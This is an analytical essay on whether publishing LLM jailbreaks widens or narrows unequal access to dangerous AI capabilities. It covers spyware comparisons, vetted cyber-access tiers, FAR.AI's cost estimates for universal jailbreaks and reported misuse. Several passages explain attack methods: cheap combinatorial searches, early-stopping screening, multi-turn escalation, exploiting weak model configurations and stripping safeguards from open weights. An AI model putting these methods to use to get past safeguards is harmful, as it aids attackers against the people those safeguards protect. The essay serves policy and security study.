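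Other victims have struggled to get any remedy. Attackers used Pegasus at least 226 times against Carlos Dada and his colleagues at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, between June 2020 and November 2021. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* that a California court dismissed their lawsuit against NSO because they had not shown that the court had jurisdiction. Their lawyers intend to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

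In Greece, the journalist Thanasis Koukakis was a target of Predator, a spyware rival to Pegasus. It took him almost five years to get a ruling that acknowledged this, according to Rijtano's *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (2026). In February 2026 an Athens court convicted three executives of Intellexa, the company that sold Predator, along with another businessman. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) notes that the prosecution did not cover those who ordered the surveillance, and that the court suspended the sentences pending appeal.

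These cases support the claim that some buyers use expensive exploits against people with far fewer resources. They also show why the objection mentions power separately from risk. The attacks on El Faro became more frequent just before it published major investigations, and Human Rights Watch found that the threat of surveillance created fear among Greek journalists. Spyware can therefore affect what reporters do even if it never reaches their phones. Some targets rely on charity for protection. Apple, for example, promised civil society groups a thousand iPhones with stronger defences for people whom spyware buyers might target.

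### Where the comparison with jailbreaks fails

The clearest difference is price. FAR.AI's cheapest attacks, at under $300 each, cost less than a twenty-thousandth of Crowdfense's top offer for an iPhone exploit. The ratio is only a rough guide, because it compares the cost of an attack with what a buyer will pay. But high market prices can't keep attacks from people with little money if they can make them cheaply themselves.

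Exploits also tend to last longer than jailbreaks. The software flaws that RAND studied typically survived for years, whereas a developer can repair a hosted model centrally. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on Substack, argues that jailbreaks become less useful as safeguards improve. It also raises the possibility that attackers save their best ones for more capable models. A secret jailbreak could then last longer and be more like a broker's exploit.

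Jailbreaks are also often easier to copy than the phone exploits that brokers sell. Those exploits are valuable partly because few people have them, and using one may take a whole spyware system. Many jailbreaks are just text that enthusiasts share freely, as *Blind Compliance* notes, so nobody needs to pay for them. Jailbreaks that need a practised user are harder to pass on.

A phone exploit gives an attacker access to a victim's messages, whereas a jailbreak usually gives an answer or some code that the attacker still has to use. Requests to a hosted model also pass through its developer's servers, where account monitoring may detect them.

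The comparison therefore works best for a secret universal jailbreak of a capable, well-protected model, and badly for a prompt on a forum. Even in the best case, it doesn't straightforwardly count against research. Brokers profit by keeping flaws from the people who could fix them, while a researcher who reports a jailbreak to the developer gives them the chance to fix it. If the fix works, the jailbreak can no longer be sold.

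### The reply that the inequality already existed

Defenders of jailbreak research can reply that it reveals an inequality that already existed. If a rich attacker could already pay someone to break a model, access was unequal before any researcher wrote about it. Stopping the research would leave the attacker's advantage in place and keep the public unaware of it.

The reply is convincing for research that gives attackers little help, such as UK AISI's aggregate figures or a paper about a prompt that already circulates widely.

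But an objector can answer that a rich attacker who is able to look for a jailbreak won't necessarily have one. The attacker might search for weeks and fail, or never think it worth trying. Rediscovery also seems fairly uncommon, at least in software. So a researcher who publishes a new method may give attackers something they would otherwise lack. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes this risk as especially significant if an attack works across several models, can be used on a large scale, or affects open-weight models.

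This answer creates a difficulty for the objector. Publication most helps people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", which excludes the most capable attackers. Suppose five people in a hundred have found a jailbreak, and a paper lets another fifteen use it. The original five now make up a quarter of those with access instead of all of them. The paper has reduced their advantage over the fifteen, but the other eighty still lack access. The group may also grow beyond twenty because, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, publishing an idea often prompts further work that makes it easier to apply.

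The objector could say instead that the inequality that matters is between attackers and their targets. A dissident is no safer when twenty people can attack her instead of five. The reply does not answer this version of the objection, but this version no longer depends on the attackers being wealthy or especially skilled. It is also much closer to the ordinary complaint that publication puts people in danger, so the objector still has to explain what inequality adds.

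## The view that open publication reduces inequality

Supporters of open publication also worry about unequal access, but they blame the inequality on safeguards and on the companies that lift them for selected users. They therefore want more jailbreaks published, whereas under the distributive objection, unequal access is a reason not to publish them.

### The argument for liberation

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is an early statement of this view. The essay, published on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. He says the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model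 itself from the public and offer a controlled service such as ChatGPT, but that whoever holds the full model then has "far more power" than the people who use the service.

Howard expects this gap to grow, because people with the full model can retrain it, study its internals and use it to build better ones. Rich organisations without access could train their own, at a cost he put at about $100 million, while less scrupulous ones could turn to theft or bribery. Society would then divide into "haves" and "have-nots", with organised crime among the haves. He prefers open-weight models and rules on risky uses of AI, and he trusts most people to use powerful models to create and protect. He limits the argument to a future in which AI becomes enormously powerful. If progress stalls, he thinks the proposed rules would be unnecessary but tolerable.

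Howard doesn't call for jailbreaks. They would close only part of the gap he describes, because someone with a working jailbreak still can't retrain the model or examine how it works.

The best-known publisher of jailbreaks goes by Pliny the Liberator, or Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and he posted a jailbreak for it about four hours later, according to VentureBeat, which interviewed him. Until OpenAI patched the flaw, anyone could paste his prompt into ChatGPT.

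His reasons are partly personal. He hates being told that he can't do something. He also told VentureBeat that removing restrictions would serve "transparency and freedom of information" and make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. He said that jailbreaks unlock useful things such as medical and financial analysis, and that disclosing them is "a public service" to developers. The show notes to *Jailbreaking AGI*, a Latent Space podcast on which he later appeared, describe guardrails as "security theater" and say that he sat out a $30,000 Anthropic bounty in a dispute that included a demand for open data. They also say that BT6, the group of 28 hackers he leads, vets its members for skill and integrity. Vetting colleagues is different from vetting a product's users, but even a group committed to radical openness evidently sees some value in vetting its members.

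Howard's complaint about insiders and Pliny's practice of giving jailbreaks away together suggest an argument about equality, though Pliny does not make it explicitly in the 2024 interview. On this argument, companies give some people abilities that they withhold from others. Determined attackers get past the safeguards anyway, so those who go without are mostly honest or unskilled. A published prompt is free to copy, and it gives these people the abilities that insiders already have.

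Pliny's claims that publishing jailbreaks widens access and that it helps developers are hard to reconcile. He said that, to his knowledge, no developer had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks, because a few retries or changed words would make it work again. If so, publication widens access for a long time but does little to help developers. It would help them more if they could repair the flaws, but then the access would be brief. He also said that models with strict content filtering were among the hardest to break, which seems to conflict with his view that filters are "relatively fruitless".

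### Who received the less guarded models

When Howard wrote, a model powerful enough to be reserved for selected organisations was mostly a prediction. In April 2026 Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gave organisations access to the model for defensive work. The launch partners, besides Anthropic, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

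About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries followed in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's rough criterion for selection was how much damage an attack on the organisation's code could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

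Some members are publicly known only through press reports. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those admitted. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* describes the Indian members as a small, undisclosed group. Outsiders can't check how consistently Anthropic applies its criterion where the members' names are secret.

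The best evidence for the liberation argument is that in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Claude Mythos 5 to the organisations already using Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Fable 5 made the model broadly available but blocked "dual-use" cyber work, which serves both attackers and defenders. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the later pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model. A member of the public and a Glasswing partner could therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers because of the safeguards.

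OpenAI had a similar arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations, and had made a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for those it approved. It also reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. According to the article, selective access lets the companies make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from criminals.

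Access to Mythos Preview seems to be worth having. Booz Allen, a consultancy in the Glasswing programme, says that one analyst used the model to review eight live systems in 12 days, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Reviews of that size used to take a larger team several months. A smaller rival without Mythos would struggle to match that speed, although Booz Allen has an interest in advertising it.

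In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with a much broader one. The company merged Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security teams and created three tiers of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with test results from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). For the test, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten multi-stage cyber operations.

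| Tier | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | Anyone can use the public models | Reviewing code, patching known flaws | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on a client's or one's own systems | 34 of 50 |
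| Specialized | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on power grids or flight systems | No figure given |

The model was the same throughout, so the rise from 0 to 34 comes from relaxing the safeguards. The benchmark measures the kind of operation that the Defense tier is meant to block, so the low score in that tier doesn't mean that Anthropic serves defenders badly.

Access kept widening after that. By November, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the verification programme. On 1 December, unwire.hk reported that verified US public-sector security teams could use it through a government version of Amazon's cloud.

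### The case for favouring defenders

Supporters accept that these programmes make access unequal. That is the purpose of **differential access**, the policy of shaping who can use an AI system's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. They argue that withholding a powerful tool from everybody leaves defenders unprepared for attackers who steal, build or download a similar model.

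The policy has three levels, which depend mainly on how dangerous the capability is:

- **Promote access:** for lower-risk capabilities, the developer releases the tool widely and may pay or help defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access:** for riskier ones, the developer vets users and gives them different permissions.
- **Deny by default:** for the most dangerous, such as a tool that would give petty criminals the abilities of a hostile state, only a few defenders get access.

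The developer then has to choose the defenders, based on how many people depend on an organisation and how safely and competently it could use the tool. A maker of operating systems does well on both criteria. A water utility with old equipment and no security team does well only on the first, but supporters still put it in the top priority group, with extra help to make up for its lack of expertise. Skilled independent researchers come next, since they can find flaws in software that many others use.

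A developer can include the water utility without giving it the model, by equipping the security company that already looks after a hundred such utilities or the supplier whose software they all run. For the most dangerous capabilities, a government could keep control of the system, use it to run simulated attacks on the utility's network and tell the utility what to repair. The utility gains some protection without having to hire an expert or pass the vetting itself.

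Supporters of tiered access acknowledge that badly designed tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, but the conditions they recommend make this likely. They say applicants for advanced capabilities should already have moderately good security and a record of handling incidents, which rules out many of the organisations that most need help. A small business on which few others depend would have low priority even if an attack would ruin it.

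The people who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, are a good test of whether this approach can include people with little money. Many are volunteers, yet hospitals and banks run their code. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) argues that access to the best AI security tools must not be concentrated among "the few with the cash and the headcount". Jim Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, one of the launch partners, and he is using an argument about equality to defend a restricted programme. He is concerned with equality among defenders, and he says that Glasswing would give maintainers the tools for free.

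Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation to support open-source security. In August it added a $35 million fund of usage credits. This money goes to organisations that help maintainers, so a volunteer who maintains a project alone depends on one of them choosing to help.

Since October, such a volunteer has also been able to apply directly for the Defense tier, which requires a paid plan and an identity check with a government-issued document. Using a Mythos model costs extra on Pro, one of Anthropic's plans for individuals. A maintainer outside the funded schemes may therefore have to pay to protect software that large companies use for free.

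### Whether a published jailbreak helps the people left out

Some people already have privileged access, but that doesn't show that jailbreaks are a good way to spread it. For example, if somebody published a prompt that reliably unlocks Fable's blocked cyber abilities, a criminal gang and the only technician at a water utility might both read it.

The gang needs only one flaw that the utility hasn't fixed, while the technician has to find the flaws that matter, confirm them, obtain fixes and install them without cutting off the water. Anthropic says checking, reporting and patching flaws is now the bottleneck even for Glasswing partners, which have far more staff than the utility. The jailbreak does little to speed up that work, so the same prompt helps the gang more than the technician.

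The technician also needs a jailbreak less, because Anthropic's public models can already review code, look for flaws in the user's own source code and suggest fixes for known problems. A jailbreak would add the ability to test whether an attack works, which is useful to a defender but essential to an attacker.

The liberation argument has merit in one case, when the classifiers block honest work by mistake. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says that the safeguards are equally robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. The improvement also reached every user of the new model, including people who would never have looked for a jailbreak.

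A jailbreak is an unreliable basis for defensive work because it may stop working in the middle of a project, and the developer may close the user's account. Pliny said in 2024 that he had received warnings but had never been banned, so an individual might take the risk. A hospital or a utility is much less likely to take it, whereas a criminal who is banned loses little and can open another account.

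Publication probably does most good for skilled researchers without an employer or a recognised qualification. Before October 2026, a jailbreak may have been the only way for some of them to get a leading model to check a flaw before they reported it, and their reports could have protected millions of people. Howard is surely right that most people aren't criminals, but most people also don't know how to secure a network, and one competent attacker can hit many victims. The honesty of most people therefore doesn't settle the outcome, which depends on how many skilled readers are defenders, how many are attackers, and how fast each group acts.

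The argument is more convincing for requests that endanger nobody else. Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak let people write explicit lyrics and ask the model to read an X-ray. Someone who can't afford a doctor might value even an unreliable reading, though a wrong one could hurt them. A narrow jailbreak for such requests would spread a benefit at little risk to third parties, whereas a universal jailbreak would also unblock instructions for an attack.

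Publication also leaves insiders with most of their advantage. Glasswing partners had Mythos months before the public had Fable, and they also had credits, shared tools and direct contact with Anthropic.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards. Advocates of publication can argue from this forecast that restriction is futile and wastes time that excluded defenders could have spent preparing. Opponents can point out that publishing a jailbreak would also end the delay for attackers.

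The case for the delay is that the partners used it to find flaws. They reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some partners. More than 33,000 of the flaws found by the partners and by Anthropic's own scans were rated critical or high severity.

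These numbers don't measure how widely the benefit spread. A repair to a widely used open-source library can protect a clinic that has never heard of Glasswing, while a repair to a bank's internal system protects the bank and its customers. The partners counted the flaws themselves, and unwire.hk notes that Anthropic hasn't published what proportion of them have been fixed.

### Whether wider vetting would meet the complaint

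For a defender who can pass the checks, vetted access is better than a jailbreak. It is lawful and fairly stable, and it doesn't help attackers the way a published jailbreak does. By December 2026 it was also much easier to get than in April, when Mythos was available only to selected organisations. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense tier applications within two days.

Access to the higher tiers still depends partly on professional standing. Individuals can't apply for Red Team access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a similar credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. These are sensible precautions against impostors, but they also exclude talented newcomers. A developer could reduce the problem by letting recognised researchers vouch for others,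 but this would favour people with good connections.

Some defenders may not need to be vetted. Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, runs Mythos on the customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't instruct the model to write an attack, and Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access. This addresses the complaint of someone who wants safer software, while giving a would-be attacker much less than a jailbreak would. So far, the product has been available only to Enterprise customers, which leaves out most volunteers and small charities.

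Extending vetted access to more people doesn't answer those who object to a company choosing who gets access at all. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it reviews applicants for the Specialized tier together with the US government. A power company outside the US might reasonably dislike that government's involvement. As the programme grows, more defenders will depend on decisions they can't control. Published reasons for refusals and an independent appeal would make those decisions fairer, but Anthropic would still control the model.

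Howard objected to that control from the start. Open weights would remove it, along with the developer's ability to repair the model or monitor its use. A published jailbreak would leave the company in control, because the model still runs on its servers and the access lasts only until the company blocks it.

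## Who can find and use a jailbreak

Both the distributive objection and the argument for open publication assume that most people can't easily jailbreak a model themselves. In 2026, anyone with the right software could jailbreak two leading models for less than $300, but two others resisted the same attacks. An attacker who finds a jailbreak also still has to act on the model's answer.

### The cost of a search

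In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe tests that FAR.AI ran in June and July 2026 to estimate what it costs to break each model. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and wrote software to combine them. They tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen.

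The combinations had to get answers to harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Those that worked on at least half of a small sample of requests were tested on a larger sample, and those that passed were tested on all 72 requests in the area. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area, so a jailbreak they call universal may help only with cyberattacks, for example.

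| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

For the two weaker models, the cost is what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. For the two stronger models, the cost is a statistical lower bound. Even if 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, so an attacker who made more attempts might still succeed.

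A price of $58 would deter very few criminals, but it applies only to those who already have FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else the figures show how the models compare, not what an attack would cost. The $58 covers queries to the model, but not the working time of the 15 people who prepared the study or of the outside specialists who reviewed half of the test requests.

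FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the toolkit sound less important by pointing out that a person could find some of the building blocks with a search engine in about fifteen minutes. But a building block isn't yet a working jailbreak. Timm and colleagues adapted most of the building blocks they used because developers patch widely circulated prompts, so an exact copy is less likely to work.

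FAR.AI also claims in its launch statement that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested", but the full results contradict this for biology. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak in either Grok 4.5 or Gemini, and Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The red-teamer, who had found ten in Grok 4.3, also found none in its successor, Grok 4.5. A model that is cheap to jailbreak overall may therefore still be hard to jailbreak in biology, the area that worries many people most.

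An average cost is also a poor guide to what a single attacker would pay. That person needs only one jailbreak, but has to be confident that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost in this case roughly as

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate

They adjust the number of candidates for near-duplicates, because ten small variations on one idea exploit the same weakness. The number of requests per candidate depends on how carefully the attacker searches. A careless attacker tests every candidate on 103 requests, the number needed for statistical confidence that it is universal. A careful one starts with 8 requests and continues only if the candidate works on at least half of them. If one candidate in twenty gets that far, the careful attacker averages 8 + 0.05 × 95, or about 13 requests per candidate, which is about an eighth of what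 the careless attacker uses.

Outside biology, Timm and colleagues estimate that the careful attacker would pay $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 on Gemini. The careless one would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. Knowing how to run a search can save thousands of dollars, and many people with some training in statistics or programming know how to do it.

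### How much skill adds

The red-teamer's combinations succeeded 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. A random searcher would need about 16 attempts on average to find one universal jailbreak in Grok, and the red-teamer would need one or two. On Gemini, the random searcher would need about 56 attempts on average and the red-teamer about two.

Skill therefore mattered more than money on the weak models, in the sense that a good choice of attack achieved as much as many extra attempts. But skill made little difference to whether an attacker could get a jailbreak. If finding one by random search costs $58, expertise can save at most that much. The red-teamer's main advantage was having many jailbreaks, so they had others to use if a developer blocked one. The red-teamer's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more areas.

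All 500 expert-guided combinations came from one person, so the results can't show how well a typical expert would do. The random search also relied on some expertise, since it drew on building blocks that FAR.AI had already selected and adapted. The two approaches tended to succeed on the same models and in the same areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on existing weak points more effective without uncovering different ones. Their automated grading missed about 24% of the answers that human graders judged successful, so the true counts may be higher.

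Attackers can partly make up for a lack of skill with patience. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the technology company Cisco tested 15 closed models with single requests and with attacks that continued over several turns. With the longer attacks, the success rate rose from low single digits to nearly 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from about 18% to 73% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from low single digits to between 11% and 16% against Claude models. Gray Swan's tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

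Persistence doesn't always help, though. Amazon's three Nova models resisted Cisco's longer attacks better than they resisted its single requests. Cisco's attacks also adapted to each refusal, which takes more skill than repeating a request. Timm and colleagues sent each of their requests ten times without a jailbreak, to imitate somebody who just keeps asking. The models refused almost all of the requests about chemistry and explosives.

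The attacker's choice of model or setting can matter as much as effort. In Cisco's tests, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst result, with 88% of the longer attacks succeeding, but turning on its reasoning mode roughly halved that rate. An attacker who knows which configuration is weak can succeed more often without more skill.

### Models that resisted the cheap attacks

Someone may still be able to break a model that passes FAR.AI's tests, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. They say these methods can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards, but are much more expensive.

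Specialists at UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which summarises OpenAI's own safety report. OpenAI says it reproduced the reported attacks and put mitigations in place. GPT-5.5 also passed FAR.AI's tests, although The Decoder reports that UK AISI had earlier broken its cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI updated those safeguards after UK AISI's test, so both results may be right.

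The claims about Fable 5 are harder to assess. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, but Anthropic denies that it was a real jailbreak. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The company had counted 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. These are a vendor's own figures, and some of the 11 may be narrow. Still, the decline suggests that people who depend on old jailbreaks have fewer that work on each new Claude model.

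Money matters more for jailbreaking models like these. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. At an illustrative price of $1 per hour, that would cost over $700,000, which a government could easily afford but a hobbyist could not. An attacker wouldn't need to spend as much, because OpenAI was trying to find every weakness and an attacker needs only one. Still, the claim that jailbreaks favour the wealthy or skilled is much more convincing for these models than for Grok 4.5.

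Which models are cheap to break can change within months. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, ranked Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom when they entered its tests in August. A later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third. FAR.AI's prices are therefore best read as a record of July 2026. Someone who relied on a weak model may find that breaking its replacement takes much more skill, and have to look for another weak model.

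### How a severity scale treats ease of access

Industry efforts to grade jailbreaks treat easy access as a danger. With its Glasswing partners, Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating comes from adding up scores on four axes:

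- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is for output at the level of a cyber expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work. A jailbreak that scores zero on this axis is CJS-0, whatever its other qualities.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero.
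- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models a person needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

Suppose two jailbreaks unlock the same attacks and are equally easy to use, but one is on a public forum and the other took a specialist team months to find. The forum jailbreak gets the higher score because more people can use it. A critic of unequal access might object more to the specialists' jailbreak, since it gives a few capable people an advantage over everyone else. That objection is compatible with the lower score, which reflects how dangerous the jailbreak is overall.

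On the capability gain axis, a jailbreak that helps experts scores higher than one that only helps novices, so the scale does reflect the danger from a small number of capable attackers. Anthropic can also raise a rating above the calculated level, but can't lower it. It might raise the rating for a jailbreak that has no near-term fix or that reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. None of the four axes takes into account who the victims are or whether the attackers are richer than them.

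The dispute that led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 shows why capability gain comes first. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested many weaker models and concluded that they could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the technique added very little to what attackers could already do, however easy it was to use. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but others can test it by giving the same code to those models.

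### Who can use the answers

An attacker with a working jailbreak still has to know whether the model's answer is right. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers they counted as successes were accurate. Their graders looked for relevant, specific answers. For technical requests, the human reviewers asked whether an expert would have something concrete to assess. An answer could meet these standards and still contain a mistake that makes it useless. A trained chemist might notice and correct the mistake, but a novice might not find out until the attempt failed.

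In its severity scale, Anthropic rates a technique's capability gain lower if the technique produces many different outputs and only some of them work, because the attacker has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

Better models may reduce the need for such judgement. Some jailbreaks used to make models noticeably less capable, but Timm and colleagues cite research by Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggesting that this loss disappears as models improve. If that is right, a novice who jailbreaks a very capable model will get answers nearly as good as the model can produce. However, the strongest models in FAR.AI's tests were also the best protected, so a novice who can only use cheap jailbreaks may only be able to jailbreak a weaker model.

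In a randomised trial of 153 novices working in a biology laboratory, help from language models made no significant difference to the primary outcome (Hong et al., 2026). This is some evidence that practical skill remains an obstacle even when a model can explain what to do. But the models dated from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable. The trial was also small, so it could have missed a modest increase in the success rate, which might still matter if thousands of people tried.

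Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about well-resourced attackers. In its June 2026 safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help them, though it didn't think the model had crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and the method and model differed from the trial's. Still, the two findings fit the view that AI helps most when someone already has a laboratory, trained staff and money.

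Expertise probably makes less difference in cyberattacks than in laboratory biology, where a novice has to carry out the instructions by hand. In a cyberattack, a novice may be able to leave many of the steps to the model. According to Penligent, the jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 worked on long tasks in which the model searched for vulnerabilities and developed exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's performance intact. A novice would still have to choose a target, notice when the model goes wrong and avoid getting caught, and expertise helps with all of this.

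### What is known about actual misuse

The best-known report of jailbreaking by a violent group concerns Boko Haram, an Islamist group based in Nigeria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the group reportedly trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks, and that some former members stated a clear willingness to use chemical or biological weapons. Timm and colleagues mention the group's use of AI in combat and daily operations, citing Antonia Juelich's report for the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (2026).

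If the account is accurate, it supports one part of the distributive objection, because Boko Haram is well armed and the villagers it attacks are much less able to defend themselves. But it weakens another part, because Boko Haram's members are hardly a technical elite and the training spares them from having to discover jailbreaks on their own. One person who understands the technique can teach many others, so many more people may be able to use a jailbreak than to find one.

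Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but don't say how the criminals got them or how much they gained from them. These criminals probably had technical skills already, so the example shows that skilled attackers find jailbreaks useful but doesn't rule out that unskilled attackers could too.

People and groups with very different resources have misused AI. Timm and colleagues list terrorist groups, lone individuals who used models in planning mass shootings and bombings, and states that used them in cyberattacks. Not all of these examples involve jailbreaks. Known cases are also a biased sample. Careful and capable attackers are presumably less likely to get caught, so a list dominated by amateurs wouldn't prove that amateurs benefit most.

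### Copied and sold jailbreaks

Most people who use a jailbreak don't need to discover it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish their findings on the social network X, because the developers' reward programmes would require them to stay silent indefinitely. A reader who sees the post before the developer does doesn't have to search for a working jailbreak. Timm and colleagues expect such prompts to become less effective once developers patch them, so this route favours people who follow the right accounts and act quickly. That takes some familiarity with the community, but not much money or technical training.

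Barton-Cooper and Gleave also relay a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid ways to report it. This is a prediction about incentives, and they give no examples of sales or prices. A government might pay a great deal for a secret universal jailbreak of one of the strongest models, as with phone exploits.

The economics are different for weak models. A seller who spent $278 finding a jailbreak for Gemini could recover the money from 28 buyers paying $10 each. Buyers could then share the prompt for free, which would make it hard to charge much more. Such sales would give many people cheap access to a jailbreak that took one person's skill to find. But the developer could discover and block the jailbreak more easily, because more people would be using it on the developer's servers.

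### Models that anyone can download

People can run open-weight models themselves, without a hosted service's safeguards. Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, also described by Help Net Security, found that attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single requests, and more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2. Removing a model's safeguards by changing its weights takes some technical skill, but one person can do it and share the altered copy.

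FAR.AI's researchers themselves used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of their harmful test requests and to produce the sample answers on which they based their grading. This gave them a model that would discuss all five areas in detail, without needing to break Claude or GPT. Its answers might not work in practice, and the same is true of the answers obtained with the jailbreaks they tested.

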